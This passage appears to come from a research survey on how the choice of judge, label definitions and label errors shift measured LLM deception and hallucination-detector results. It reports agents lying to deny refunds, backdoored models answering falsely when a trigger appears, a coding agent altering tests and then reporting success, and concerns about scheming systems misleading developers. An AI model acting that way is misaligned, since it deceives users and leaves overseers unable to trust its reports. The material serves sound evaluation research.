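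GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 gave different labels to 26 of GPT-5.5's 120 transcripts, even though the overall rates at which they flagged transcripts were only two points apart. At least one of them flagged 36 transcripts, and both flagged only 10. These figures imply that GPT-5.5 flagged 22 and Opus 4.7 flagged 24, which gives a kappa of about 0.30. Opus 4.7 more often flagged mild concessions under repeated pressure from the user, and GPT-5.5 more often flagged literal factual lapses. A detector would therefore be trained or tested on quite different "deceptive" examples depending on which model's labels were used.

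The detailed criteria did not cause the disagreement. Fogliato and colleagues asked the judges for a single overall verdict instead, using the same definition of deception. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each passed 84% of the transcripts but still disagreed on 20, including 15 on which they had disagreed before. Grok 4.3 passed 99%.

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 differed mainly over which transcripts to flag. When both flagged a transcript, the criteria they marked overlapped substantially. Across all 360 transcripts from the three systems, GPT-5.5 flagged 125, Opus 4.7 flagged 68 and Grok 4.3 flagged 11.

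The choice of judge also affects which weakness an evaluation identifies. GPT-5.5 rated all three systems weakest at avoiding materially false assertions, while Grok 4.3 rated them weakest at holding their position under pressure over several turns. A developer who used only one of these judges might work on a weakness that the other would rank much lower.

Because one failed criterion fails the whole transcript, the number of criteria also affects the results. Suppose a judge wrongly marks each criterion as failed with probability α, independently of the others. If k criteria apply, the judge fails a faultless transcript with probability 1 − (1 − α)<sup>k</sup>. With ten criteria and a 2% error rate on each, this probability is 18%. Splitting one broad criterion into several narrow ones can therefore lower the reported pass rate even if the system hasn't changed. Real errors are probably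 not independent, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

### How much evidence a judge should require

Even with a fixed judge and fixed criteria, evaluators still have to decide how clear a violation must be. Fogliato and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 two alternative instructions for the six forbidden behaviours. The first was to flag any plausible evidence, including in borderline cases. The second was to flag only direct, unambiguous evidence and give the system the benefit of the doubt. About 80% of transcripts passed under the first instruction and more than 90% under the second.

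They also measured how much the rate varies when nothing substantive changes. All figures in this table come from audits of GPT-5.5.

| What changed | Share of transcripts that passed |
|---|---|
| Nothing: the same judge labelled the same transcripts five more times | 81% to 83% |
| Nothing: three new sets of conversations from the same scenarios | 82% to 87% |
| The situation in the scenario | 77% to 87% |
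| The simulated user, from Grok 4.3 to GPT-5.5 | 82% to above 90% |
| The evidence required | about 80% to above 90% |
| The judge | 80% to 95% |

Changing the judge moved the rate by 15 points, while random variation for one judge on fixed transcripts was two points. The effect of the evidence standard is also well outside that range, but the two-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 is within it. Some of their 26 disagreements may also be random, since individual labels can change from one call to the next even when the overall rate is stable.

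These comparisons are all between judges, so they can't show which judge is right, or whether 80% or 95% is closer to what careful people would say. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that a gap between two systems should probably not decide a release if it is smaller than the shift that a reasonable change of judge or evidence standard would cause. By that rule, their data do not support choosing either GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7 over the other for honesty.

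### Honesty scores and their cutoffs

Some studies give numbers for how much evidence a label requires, which makes that choice easier to inspect. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies models that Chinese developers trained to censor sensitive topics. These models often refuse, deflect or state falsehoods when asked about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, but they occasionally answer correctly. The researchers infer that the models know the truth and have learned to suppress it.

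For each of 90 questions, the researchers collected facts from 20 answers by GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model, and had Gemini 3 Flash verify the facts. The same verifier then compared the censored models' answers with these facts. It recorded which facts each answer mentioned or contradicted and gave the answer an "honesty score" from 0 to 100. Despite its name, the score measures how accurate and complete an answer is, not whether it matches what the model believes.

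To test lie detectors, Casademunt and colleagues had to turn these measurements into two classes. They used one main definition and two variants.

| Definition | Truthful | Untruthful | Remaining answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | score above 50, more than 50% of the facts, none contradicted | score of 50 or less, at most 50% of the facts | dropped |
| Strict | score of 70 or more, more than 60% of the facts, none contradicted | score below 25, less than 10% of the facts | dropped |
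| Loose | score above 50 | score of 50 or less | none |

Suppose a model is asked how people remember Tiananmen and mentions only candles. The answer contradicts no facts, but it covers perhaps 20% of them and might score 40. It counts as untruthful under the main and loose definitions and is excluded under the strict one. A longer answer that scores 60 but contradicts one fact counts as truthful under the loose definition and is excluded under the other two. MASK would not count the answer about candles as a lie, because it counts only explicit falsehoods and ignores omissions. Counting omissions is reasonable for censorship, where withholding information is much of the aim, but it means that answers with no false statements can be labeled "untruthful".

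Casademunt and colleagues chose the cutoff of 50 by reading responses. They treat GPT-4.1 mini's high accuracy in detecting lies as confirmation that the cutoff is sound. This is weak support because GPT-4.1 mini also supplied the facts behind the labels, so its judgments are likely to match them.

The comparison of definitions is more persuasive. The main result was that a censored model, asked to evaluate its own answer as if another model had written it, detects falsehoods nearly as well as GPT-4.1 mini. The researchers report that neither variant definition changes the results qualitatively. The loose variant is the harder test because it keeps the ambiguous answers, which the other definitions remove and any detector would probably find hardest.

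Some independent evidence also supports the assumption behind these labels that the model knows the truth. After training on general honesty data unrelated to the censored topics, the smaller of the two main models revealed 73% of the facts over ten attempts at each question, up from 26%. It must already have known most of what it had been leaving out. The remaining 27% may include facts it never knew, and a false statement about one of those would be an error rather than a lie.

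### Findings that survive a change of judge

In other studies, the choice of judge affected the conclusions much less than it affected the ranking of systems in ASSERT. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, in which a model plays a customer-service agent and a customer may be entitled to a refund that the company would prefer not to pay. Before the conversation, the model sees the policy and the customer's record and answers a neutral question about what the customer is owed. The benchmark excludes cases where the model answers this question wrongly, so it does not count ignorance of the entitlement as lying.

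In one condition, the agent has a business incentive to deny the refund but no instruction to lie. In another, it is instructed to deny the refund and invent a reason. Across eighteen models, the agents lied in about 24% of cases under the incentive alone and 69% when instructed. GPT-5.1 judged whether the agent had lied and had to quote the false claim. A program counted the lie only if the quotation matched something the agent had written. On 60 items that people had also labelled, GPT-5.1's agreement with the human labels had a kappa of 0.815.

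The researchers then gave stored conversations from three of the models to four other judges. The lying rates moved by 3 to 7 points on average, and by 20 in the worst case. With every judge, instructed agents still lied more than agents with only an incentive. The difference between these two conditions was about 45 points, much larger than the average shifts. With every judge, lies also succeeded more often and were detected less often when the customer began with more trust in the agent.

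Some figures were much less stable than the lying rate. With GPT-5.4 mini as judge, the share of lies that the customer detected differed from GPT-5.1's figure by an average of 27 points.

The definition of a lie also affected the measured lying rates more than the comparisons between conditions and models. The knowledge check covers only what the customer is owed, but the judge also counts other false claims, such as an invented fee. When the researchers counted only lies in conversations where the agent never mentioned what the customer was owed, the lying rate across fifteen models fell from 21.9% to 14.7% under the incentive and from 63.3% to 52.1% under instruction. The contrast between the conditions remained, and the order of the models stayed broadly similar, with rank correlations of 0.90 and 0.83.

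Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, report even closer agreement. They change a small share of a model's weights so that it tells the truth when instructed to lie, and compare this edit with other methods. To label lies, they first ask the unedited model each question plainly and drop the questions it gets wrong. A reply to a remaining question counts as a lie if it contradicts the unedited model's plain answer. On one of their two benchmarks, a keyword program labels the clear replies and passes only the rest to a judge.

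Two judges, GPT-5.6 and the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B, produced labels that agreed with a kappa of 0.83. Switching between them did not reverse any reported lead. For Llama-3.1-8B, the edited model's lead over one rival method, which adjusts the model's activations as it runs, was 4.4 points with GPT-5.6 as the judge and 3.3 with Qwen2.5-7B. For Falcon3-3B, the leads were 6.6 and 7.0 points, respectively.

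Two differences probably explain why these results are steadier than those in ASSERT. First, the judges had a simpler task, which was to check a claim against a written policy or a reply against a true-or-false statement. The judges in ASSERT had to weigh omissions, tone and pressure over six turns. Second, the comparisons that held were between conditions or methods applied to the same models. A judge that is lenient toward one model's writing style will be lenient on both sides of such a comparison, so much of the bias cancels, whereas it remains in a comparison between different models.

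The effect of changing the judge or scoring rule also depends on the behaviour being tested. Fogliato and colleagues repeated their analysis for three other behaviours. For one of them, inferring sensitive attributes such as a user's religion, none of the changes they tried moved the overall rate by more than about 6 points.

### The shortage of certain examples

All of these methods rely on the assumption that, if the judge works well, the labels identify real cases of deception. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind dispute this for the kind of deception that worries them most, in which an advanced AI system deliberately misleads its developers. To test detectors for it, they need examples that everyone can confidently call strategic deception, along with honest ones for comparison. They argue that the field does not have these examples.

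One difficulty is that deceptive behaviour need not involve a plan to change what someone believes. Smith and colleagues borrow a scale from research on animals. A stick insect deceives by its shape and can't stop. An opossum plays dead by instinct in response to a threat. Only the third example, a poker player's bluff, is strategic, because the player bluffs based on what the opponent will think and would act differently if the opponent were likely to see through it.

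A model that researchers trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice is probably closer to an opossum playing dead than to a person lying. A single transcript isn't enough to tell the two apart, however good the judge is. Doing so requires further experiments that vary what the other party knows and check whether the model adapts.

Role-play causes a second problem, and MASK is one of the main examples. In one scenario, the system prompt tells the model it is a Secret Service agent guarding a facility that holds classified documents, and the president asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied it but also described its rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. MASK's rules would label this a lie. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to deceive anyone, since an actor who speaks false lines to an audience isn't lying.

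To test this, the researchers asked several Google models whether system prompts from MASK resembled those in real use. The larger and newer models rated most of them much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When asked what job the prompt's writer most likely had, Gemini 2.5 Pro often answered that the writer was an AI safety researcher. The researchers concede that such questions may themselves raise the suspicion. A model that calls a scenario artificial when asked may not have considered whether it was artificial while responding to it.

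The third problem is that a prompt meant to make a model contradict its belief can change the belief instead. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company. If Gemini's usual answers are taken as its belief, every later claim to be Qwen would be a lie. But Gemini kept to the new identity through ordinary questioning and gave it up only when faced with strong contrary evidence or prompts close to a jailbreak. It did not persist in this way when the prompt said "Pretend you are Qwen". Smith and colleagues conclude that the original prompt had probably changed what the model believed about itself, which would make its answers honest.

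GPT-4o's admissions in the follow-up test by Ren and colleagues answer part of this criticism. If a model says afterwards that its statement was false, the pressure prompt probably did not change its belief. The admissions don't rule out role-play, because a model that was playing a role would also say afterwards that its statement was false.

These problems stem from a general difficulty in attributing beliefs and goals. People usually infer an animal's beliefs from its behavior, because they know roughly what it wants, such as food or safety. A language model's beliefs and goals are both uncertain, and its beliefs shift with the context. A chatbot also only produces text, so there is often no action to compare with its words.

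The argument concerns only strategic deception. A press officer who receives a false statistic from a chatbot is misled whether or not the chatbot was role-playing. Smith and colleagues accept that such behaviour does harm, but they expect ordinary testing and training to deal with much of it, and they call MASK highly valuable. They mainly object to using MASK's labels as proof that a detector would catch a scheming system.

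The paper examines five ways around the shortage and finds all of them useful but incomplete. The simplest is to look for known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent. The evaluator then doesn't have to judge intent, which is the hardest part of the label, but must still establish what the model believes and decide whether lines spoken in a role count as lies.

Training can also make it unclear what a model believes. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) tested models that other researchers had trained to answer falsely whenever a message contained a harmless trigger, such as an informal greeting. When asked, some of these models rated their false answers as likely to be correct. They may have come to believe the answers, or they may only have learned to rate them highly. Asad and colleagues caution that such ratings do not directly establish what a model believes.

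Labels can also come from the model's written reasoning, which sometimes contains a plan to mislead. In their main experiments, Asad and colleagues gave GPT-5 Nano the question, the reasoning, the answer and the correct response. They told it to report deception only if there was evidence of an attempt to mislead, and to exclude honest mistakes and deceptive plans that the tested model considered but rejected. Its labels matched human labels well, with an F1 of 0.916 for deceptive responses.

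Smith and colleagues consider such labels sound for the models of 2025, but they object that deception without written reasoning would be labelled honest. The rule that Asad and colleagues use does label a response non-deceptive when the evidence is insufficient. A detector that performs well on these labels may have learned to recognise only deception that the model spells out, and more capable models might deceive without writing down their reasoning.

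Researchers can also train a model to hold a chosen false belief, for instance by fine-tuning it on invented documents, so they know the belief in advance. But they still have to check whether the training worked, which means determining what the model believes. If they also train the model to hide the belief, its answers can no longer confirm it. Smith and colleagues suggest choosing beliefs that affect behaviour in other ways, such as a belief about the user's gender.

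Studying models as they carry out real tasks gives better evidence of what they believe, because their actions can contradict their words. For example, a coding agent that alters the tests and then reports success leaves a record of both the change and the claim. But real tasks also add innocent explanations, such as misread instructions or habits picked up in training, and current models may not deceive strategically in these settings. Smith and colleagues are still optimistic about this approach, partly because a detector that catches a specific, well-described misbehaviour is useful whatever the cause.

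The last possibility, which Smith and colleagues do not rule out, is that detectors developed on simple lies will also work on strategic deception. But nobody can test this without labelled examples of strategic deception, and a developer would want such a test before halting a deployment because of a detector's alarm.

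## How label errors change detector scores and rankings

Detector papers seldom check the labels their results depend on. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation. In 61 of them, software decided which answers were correct, and only 14 of those compared its decisions with human judgments. About 60% of the papers used AUROC to evaluate their detectors.

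Labeling errors that are unrelated to the detectors' scores lower the measured AUROC of useful detectors but don't change their order. If the errors are related to the scores, a poor detector can outrank a good one.

### Errors unrelated to the detector's score

Let A be the AUROC a detector would get with perfect labels. Let a be the share of answers labelled false that are really correct, and b the share of answers labelled correct that are really false. Label errors are unrelated to the detector's score if correct answers have the same distribution of scores whether or not the labeler mislabels them, and the same is true of false answers.

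The observed AUROC is the probability that a random answer labelled false scores higher than a random answer labelled correct. There are four kinds of such pairs.

| The answer labelled false is really | The answer labelled correct is really | Share of pairs | Probability that the answer labelled false scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | correct | (1 − a)(1 − b) | A |
| false | false | (1 − a)b | 1/2 |
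| correct | correct | a(1 − b) | 1/2 |
| correct | false | ab | 1 − A |

In the two middle rows, both answers come from the same group, so each is equally likely to score higher. In the last row, both labels are wrong and the comparison runs backwards. Multiplying the last two columns and adding the four products gives

observed AUROC = (1 − a)(1 − b)A + (1 − a)b/2 + a(1 − b)/2 + ab(1 − A),

which simplifies to

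observed AUROC = 1/2 + (1 − a − b)(A − 1/2).

If a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 scores 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.71, and one with a true AUROC of 0.75 scores 0.675. Both detectors keep 70% of their margin above 0.5, so their order stays the same, but the gap between them narrows from 0.05 to 0.035, which makes a small test more likely to rank them incorrectly.

Santilli and colleagues prove an equivalent result and give the condition under which rankings hold on average, which amounts to a + b < 1. Beyond that point, the labels are worse than random and the ranking reverses. (They call 1 − b and 1 − a the true-positive and true-negative rates, but these names usually refer to shares of the truly positive and truly negative answers.)

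The shares a and b also differ from the false-positive and false-negative rates defined in the first section, because they depend on how many answers are false. Suppose a labeler mislabels 10% of correct answers and 10% of false ones. If half of the answers are false, a and b are both 0.1, and a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74. If only 10 of 100 answers are false, the labeler marks 9 of them false, along with 9 of the 90 correct ones. Half of its "false" labels are then wrong, so a is 0.5, b is about 0.01, and the AUROC becomes 0.65. A detector that worked equally well on two models would therefore get a lower AUROC on the more accurate one.

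Ielanskyi and colleagues give a simpler formula for a labeler that flips each label with probability p:

observed AUROC = (1 − 2p)A + p.

This is the formula above with a = b = p, which requires equal numbers of correct and false answers, as the derivation assumes. In the example with 10 false answers in 100, this version would predict 0.74 instead of 0.65.

*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) gives a related result that also assumes equal numbers. If e of N labels are wrong at random, AUROC is expected to change by about (e/N)|2A − 1|, where A is the detector's true AUROC. With 5% of labels wrong, a detector at 0.80 would lose about 0.03 and one at 0.95 about 0.045. The paper adds that the change can be large for any value of A if the errors fall on the answers where they affect AUROC most.

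A judge's verdict can change with the sampling, the prompt or the underlying model. Ielanskyi and colleagues estimated that with a single randomly chosen judge configuration, the standard deviation of a measured AUROC can reach 0.04, or roughly ±0.08 at 95% confidence. Many differences between detectors are smaller than that margin. Averaging over several judges reduces this variation.

### Shared bias in eight answers

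A shared bias is a property, such as length, that affects both the labeler's errors and the detector's scores. Suppose four answers are correct and four are false, and half of each group are long. The labeler marks every false answer as false, but it also marks the long correct answers as false. One detector flags every long answer, and the other detects truth perfectly.

| Answers | Label given | Length counter's score | Truth detector's score |
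|---|---|---|---|
| 2 correct, short | correct | 0 | 0 |
| 2 correct, long | false | 1 | 0 |
| 2 false, short | false | 0 | 1 |
| 2 false, long | false | 1 | 1 |

With true labels, there are 16 pairs of one false and one correct answer. The length counter ranks four pairs correctly and four incorrectly and ties on eight, for an AUROC of 0.50. The truth detector ranks all 16 correctly, for an AUROC of 1.00.

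The labeler marks six answers as false and two as correct, which makes 12 pairs. The length counter now ranks eight pairs correctly and ties on four, because four of the six answers labelled false are long and both answers labelled correct are short. Its AUROC rises to 10/12 ≈ 0.83. The truth detector also ranks eight pairs correctly and ties on four, so its AUROC falls to 0.83, the same as the length counter's.

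Here a is 2/6 and b is 0, so the formula for unrelated errors gives 0.83 for the truth detector and 0.50 for the length counter. The truth detector's score therefore falls only as much as it would with unrelated errors, and the two detectors tie entirely because the length counter's score rises.

A third detector could beat both by flagging any answer that is false or long. Its AUROC is 0.75 with true labels but 1.00 with these labels, because it uses the same rule as the labeler.

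Ielanskyi and colleagues also give a formula for biased labels, but it understates this effect because it assumes that a correct answer wrongly labelled false has an even chance of outscoring a correctly labelled one. In the example, the wrongly labelled answers are the long ones, so the length counter always scores them higher, which accounts for half of its gain.

### The same detectors under seven labelers

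Santilli and colleagues prove that a bias shared by the labeler and the detector pushes AUROC in a predictable direction. The measured AUROC is too high if the labeler tends to wrongly accept answers that the detector scores as safe and wrongly reject those it scores as suspicious, and too low if the tendency is reversed. The proof applies to any shared property, not only length. For example, a rare word in an answer can raise the model's uncertainty and reduce the answer's overlap with the reference. The theorem doesn't show how large the distortion is in practice, and rankings change only if the bias affects some detectors more than others.

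To measure the effect of label errors, one study tested eight detectors on four question-answering datasets and four models with about 7 billion parameters each. It labelled the answers with seven labelers and kept everything else the same.

Some detectors' scores depend on answer length because of how they are calculated. Sequence probability multiplies the probabilities that the model gave to each token of its answer. If every token has probability 0.9, a 10-token answer has a probability of about 0.35 and a 30-token answer about 0.04. The longer answer is scored as much less certain, although every token was equally probable. Perplexity averages over the tokens, so it is the same for both answers. Other detectors, including some forms of semantic entropy, use sequence probabilities, so their scores can also depend on length.

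The ranking of the detectors changed with the labeler. Sequence probability, perplexity and probes moved the most. Santilli and colleagues included the number of tokens and characters in the answer as two baselines. These did about as well as real detectors when labels came from word overlap or embedding similarity, but came last with labels from a judge. The three labelers that agreed best with people (a prompted judge, AlignScore and ROUGE-L recall) gave more stable rankings.

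Shared length bias would produce this pattern. ROUGE-L F1 effectively limits how long an answer can be and still be labeled true. It therefore labels long correct answers false, and a detector that flags long answers gets credit for flagging them. Santilli and colleagues suggest that an earlier benchmark ranked sequence probability too highly for this reason.

The direction of the length bias depends on the labeler. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that widely used implementations of two other overlap scores return zero when the answer or the reference is too short: under two words for ROUGE-2 and under four for BLEU. Every very short answer then counts as false, which would favour a detector that flags short answers.

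### Re-scoring published detectors

*The Illusion of Progress* compares labels from ROUGE-L F1, with a cutoff of 0.3, to labels from GPT-4o mini. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answered about 11,600 questions from NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD, with SQuAD's passages left out. The prompt asked for answers as brief as possible, but the models often gave longer ones.

Three people marked each of 200 Mistral answers to help decide which labeler to trust. Both labelers labeled as false 95.7% of the answers that people considered false. But people agreed with only 40.1% of ROUGE-L's "false" labels, compared with 73.6% of the judge's.

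These percentages apply only to the sample, because the researchers chose it to include many conflicts between the two labelers. When two labelers disagree on a two-way label, exactly one matches the human label, so a sample with many conflicts exaggerates the difference between them. It also contains fewer easy answers that both label correctly. The study is good evidence that people usually agree with the judge when the labelers disagree, but it doesn't show how often either labeler is wrong on the full datasets.

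The table shows each detector's AUROC with both sets of labels, averaged over the three datasets. EigenScore, eRank and LogDet read the model's internal activations. The detector in the last row uses only the length of the answer.

| Detector | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
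| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| LogDet | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |
| Answer length | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |

For both models, answer length ranks first with ROUGE-L labels, while semantic entropy ranks first with the judge's labels. EigenScore and eRank, whose scores rise strongly with answer length, lose much of their apparent advantage under the judge's labels.

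The paper's headline result is a 45.9% drop in perplexity's AUROC on Mistral's NQ-Open answers, from 0.852 to 0.584. This percentage is the difference of 0.268 divided by the final value. Relative to the starting value, the drop is 31%. The lead over chance is a more informative measure, because an AUROC of 0.5 is chance. That lead falls from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of 76%.

Eight of the 36 combinations of detector, model and dataset had a higher AUROC with the judge's labels, and seven of those eight involved Llama. For example, the AUROC of semantic entropy on Llama's TriviaQA answers rose from 0.769 to 0.832. The paper's conclusion that performance falls steeply "across all methods" is therefore too strong.

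Random labeling errors cannot explain perplexity's high score with ROUGE-L. ROUGE-L accepted 7.8% of Mistral's NQ-Open answers, while the judge accepted 39.0%. If the judge is right, at least a third of ROUGE-L's "false" labels are wrong. Random errors at that rate would have lowered perplexity's score from 0.584 with the judge's labels to about 0.555, but its score with ROUGE-L was 0.852. Noise in the judge's labels is also an unlikely explanation, because a and b would have to add up to 0.76 to turn a true 0.852 into 0.584. The labeling errors must therefore be related to the scores perplexity gives the answers.

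The effect of answer length is less clear for perplexity than for EigenScore. The paper reports that perplexity rises with answer length for Llama but falls with it for Mistral, which should lower perplexity's AUROC for Mistral when long answers are labeled false. None of the AUROCs in the paper is below 0.5, so the researchers may have reversed a detector's scores whenever that raised its AUROC. This would explain how perplexity could do well with ROUGE-L labels despite the negative correlation. It would also make weak detectors look better than they would be in real use, where nobody can choose the direction after seeing the labels.

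Answer length looks like a weaker detector when the labelers agree more closely. Further evidence comes from adding five sample questions with short answers to the prompt. With these examples, ROUGE-L accepted 28.1% of Llama's NQ-Open answers and the judge accepted 29.2%. The average AUROC of answer length for Llama was also similar under both, at 0.692 and 0.671. Mistral's answers stayed longer, and ROUGE-L accepted 20.9% of them on NQ-Open while the judge accepted 35.8%. Averaged over the three datasets, the AUROC of answer length for Mistral was still 0.865 with ROUGE-L, compared with 0.693 with the judge.

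### How much length really reveals

Even with the judge's labels, length predicts false answers better than chance, because false answers tend to be longer. In one test on TriviaQA, Mistral's wrong answers were more than twice as long on average as its right ones. A detector that uses length may therefore be using a real signal, but ROUGE-L labels greatly overstate how well it works.

*The Illusion of Progress* also tests a detector that averages the length of several sampled answers to the same question. With sample questions in the prompt and the judge's labels, average length reached an AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral, close to semantic entropy's 0.732. For Llama, the figures were 0.721 and 0.773. Across the six combinations of model and dataset, average length beat semantic entropy once and tied with it once. A detector that needs access to a model's activations should at least beat this baseline,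 but EigenScore did not for Mistral.

How well length separates right answers from wrong ones depends on the prompt. When prompted for detailed answers, Mistral gave right and wrong answers of almost the same average length, 196.9 and 197.1. A detector that relied on length would lose most of its value in an application that asks for long answers.

Accuracy also fell in this test, from 69.7% with the concise prompt to 60.4% with the detailed one. The researchers conclude that longer answers are more likely to contain errors, although an appendix argues that length results from other causes and does not directly cause the errors. The judge that supplied the labels may also have been stricter with long answers. Separating these explanations would require human labels for both sets of answers.

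The repetition test shows that a detector's measured score can improve without any change in the facts. The researchers duplicated the sentences in Mistral's answers and recalculated the AUROC with ROUGE-L labels.

| Dataset | Original answers | 1 repetition | 2 repetitions | 4 repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.852 | 0.935 | 0.955 | 0.964 |
| SQuAD | 0.842 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.948 |
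| TriviaQA | 0.843 | 0.901 | 0.907 | 0.919 |

Repeating a correct answer lowers its ROUGE-L precision without making it false. A two-word answer that contains a one-word reference scores 0.67. Repeated four more times, the answer has ten words and scores 0.18, below the cutoff. Only a one-word answer would still pass, at 0.33. The label then mostly depends on whether the original answer was extremely short, which a detector that responds to length can easily predict.

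The paper doesn't name the detector in this test. The starting values match perplexity's on NQ-Open and TriviaQA but not on SQuAD. Without knowing the detector, readers can't easily tell how much of the improvement came from changed labels and how much from changed detector scores. Real models also rarely repeat every sentence four times, so the test shows a weakness in the measurement but not how much it inflated any published result.

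### Choosing a favourable labeler

If rankings depend on the labeler, a researcher can try several labelers and report the one that makes a new detector look best. Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how much this could improve a method's ranking. They compared 14 methods, including simple baselines, by how often each ranked in the top three on question-answering tests. Their reference ranking averages over several judges. For each method, they then looked for the labeler and settings that improved its position.

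| Method | In the top three, reference ranking | In the top three, favourable labeler |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest token probability | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Perplexity | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| Probability of the most likely answer (G-NLL) | 37.5% | 68.8% |
| Answer length | 31.2% | 56.2% |
| Semantic entropy | 12.5% | 33.3% |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 56.2% | 66.7% |
| TokenSAR | 6.2% | 6.2% |

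With a favourable labeler, Perplexity ranked in the top three in nearly one test in two, up from one in eight. A method ranked at random would place in the top three about 21% of the time, so the choice of labeler can make a below-average method look strong. TokenSAR, which weights each token by how much it matters to the meaning, was the only one of the 14 methods that gained nothing.

These figures show the most that selection could achieve, and picking the best of many results inevitably produces some improvement. The number of tests is also small. Most of the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests 16 tests, so a single test can change a figure by about 6 points. Perplexity's 44.4% is not a multiple of one sixteenth, so its two figures may cover different tests.

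Ielanskyi and colleagues do not accuse anyone of choosing labelers this way. It could happen without any intent to mislead, for example if a team tries several cutoffs while developing a detector and keeps the one that gives the clearest results. Published papers use various cutoffs, so a team could easily do this.

### Good detectors can lose the most

Ilia and Aziz ranked seven detectors by AUROC, first with human labels and then with each of several automatic labelers. Four small models answered 100 questions from TriviaQA and 200 from AmbigQA, a dataset in which some questions have more than one reasonable reading. One person labelled every answer and a second person labelled some of them, and their agreement had kappas of 0.88 and 0.75.

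The labelers fall into good, medium and bad groups by how well their labels matched the human ones, with F1 scores of 0.7 and 0.3 as the boundaries. The table follows the detector that ranked first with human labels in six of the 12 combinations of model and question set. P(True) is the probability a model gives to "true" when asked whether its own answer is correct. Semantic confidence measures how rarely other sampled answers contradict that answer.

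| Questions and model | Best detector with human labels | Average rank, good labelers | Average rank, medium labelers | Average rank, bad labelers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Llama 8B | Stated confidence | 2.3 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen 7B | Semantic confidence | 1.5 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| AmbigQA ambiguous, Llama 8B | P(True) | 1.4 | 3.3 | 6.4 |
| AmbigQA ambiguous, Qwen 7B | P(True) | 1.5 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
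| AmbigQA unambiguous, Llama 3B | Length-normalised sequence probability | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| AmbigQA unambiguous, Qwen 0.5B | Length-normalised sequence probability | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

With bad labelers, the best detector fell to an average rank between 4.4 and 6.4 in nine of the 12 combinations. The ranking nearly reversed on Qwen 7B's TriviaQA answers. Predictive entropy came last there with human labels but had an average rank of 1.3 with bad labelers.

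Some of this decline would happen with any noisy labels, because a detector that starts in first place can only move down. Small samples add to the noise, especially if a strict labeler accepts only a few of 100 answers. But if the labels carried no information, every detector would have an average rank of 4 out of 7. Ranks of 5 or 6 suggest that the bad labelers' errors systematically favoured other detectors.

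In all three exceptional combinations, where the best detector stayed near the top even with bad labelers, that detector was sequence probability or its length-normalised version. A plausible reason is that labelers such as exact matching accept mainly short answers in standard wording, and models tend to give these a high probability, so the labeler and the detector favour the same answers.

Ilia and Aziz also found that a labeler's agreement with people predicts only roughly how well it will rank detectors. Two labelers that make the same number of errors can rank detectors differently, because the ranking depends on which answers they get wrong.

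### Whether a judge removes shared bias or replaces it

The evidence so far favours judges over overlap scores. Judges' labels agree better with human labels, and detectors that only measure length lose most of their apparent skill when judges supply the labels. Several recent papers have switched to judges for this reason, including Deng and colleagues' paper, which cites the label noise from ROUGE-L. But a judge's errors can still be related to a detector's scores through properties other than length.

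The risk is clearest when the same model is both judge and detector. Suppose a model gives five correct and five false answers, and two of the false ones are misconceptions that it rates as true with high confidence. A detector such as P(True), which prompts the model about its own answers, gives a high hallucination score to the other three false answers and the same low score to the remaining seven. With true labels, it ranks 15 of the 25 pairs of false and correct answers correctly and ties on 10, so its AUROC is 0.80.

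If the same model is also the judge and labels its two misconceptions as correct, the three answers labelled false all have high scores and the seven labelled correct all have low scores, so the AUROC rises to 1.00. If an unrelated judge instead labels two of the five false answers as correct at random, b is 2/7 and the expected AUROC is 0.71. Both judges make two errors in ten and agree with people equally often, but the first makes the detector look better than it is and the second makes it look worse.

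Santilli and colleagues acknowledge this risk but expect the effect to be limited because judges make relatively few errors. The reference answer also helps, since even a judge that shares the misconception has less reason to accept "Spain" when it sees "Portugal" as the reference. But as the section on judges described, judges sometimes overrule a reference that conflicts with what they have learned, and they accept their own false answers more often than those of other models.

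Related models can learn the same misconceptions, so a judge from the same family carries a similar risk. A judge's preference for easily predicted text, described earlier, could also raise a perplexity detector's score, because the judge would tend to accept the answers that the detector rates as safe. In *The Illusion of Progress*, perplexity scored much lower with the judge's labels than with ROUGE-L's, at least for Mistral, so any such bias from the judge was much weaker there than the bias from ROUGE-L.

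Hedging could have a similar effect, since most judges in the study described earlier rejected more correct answers when they were hedged. A detector based on a model's expressed confidence would flag the same answers, and the judge's errors would make those flags count as correct. Santilli and colleagues suggest that judges and detectors might share biases related to vocabulary and writing style, but they did not test this.

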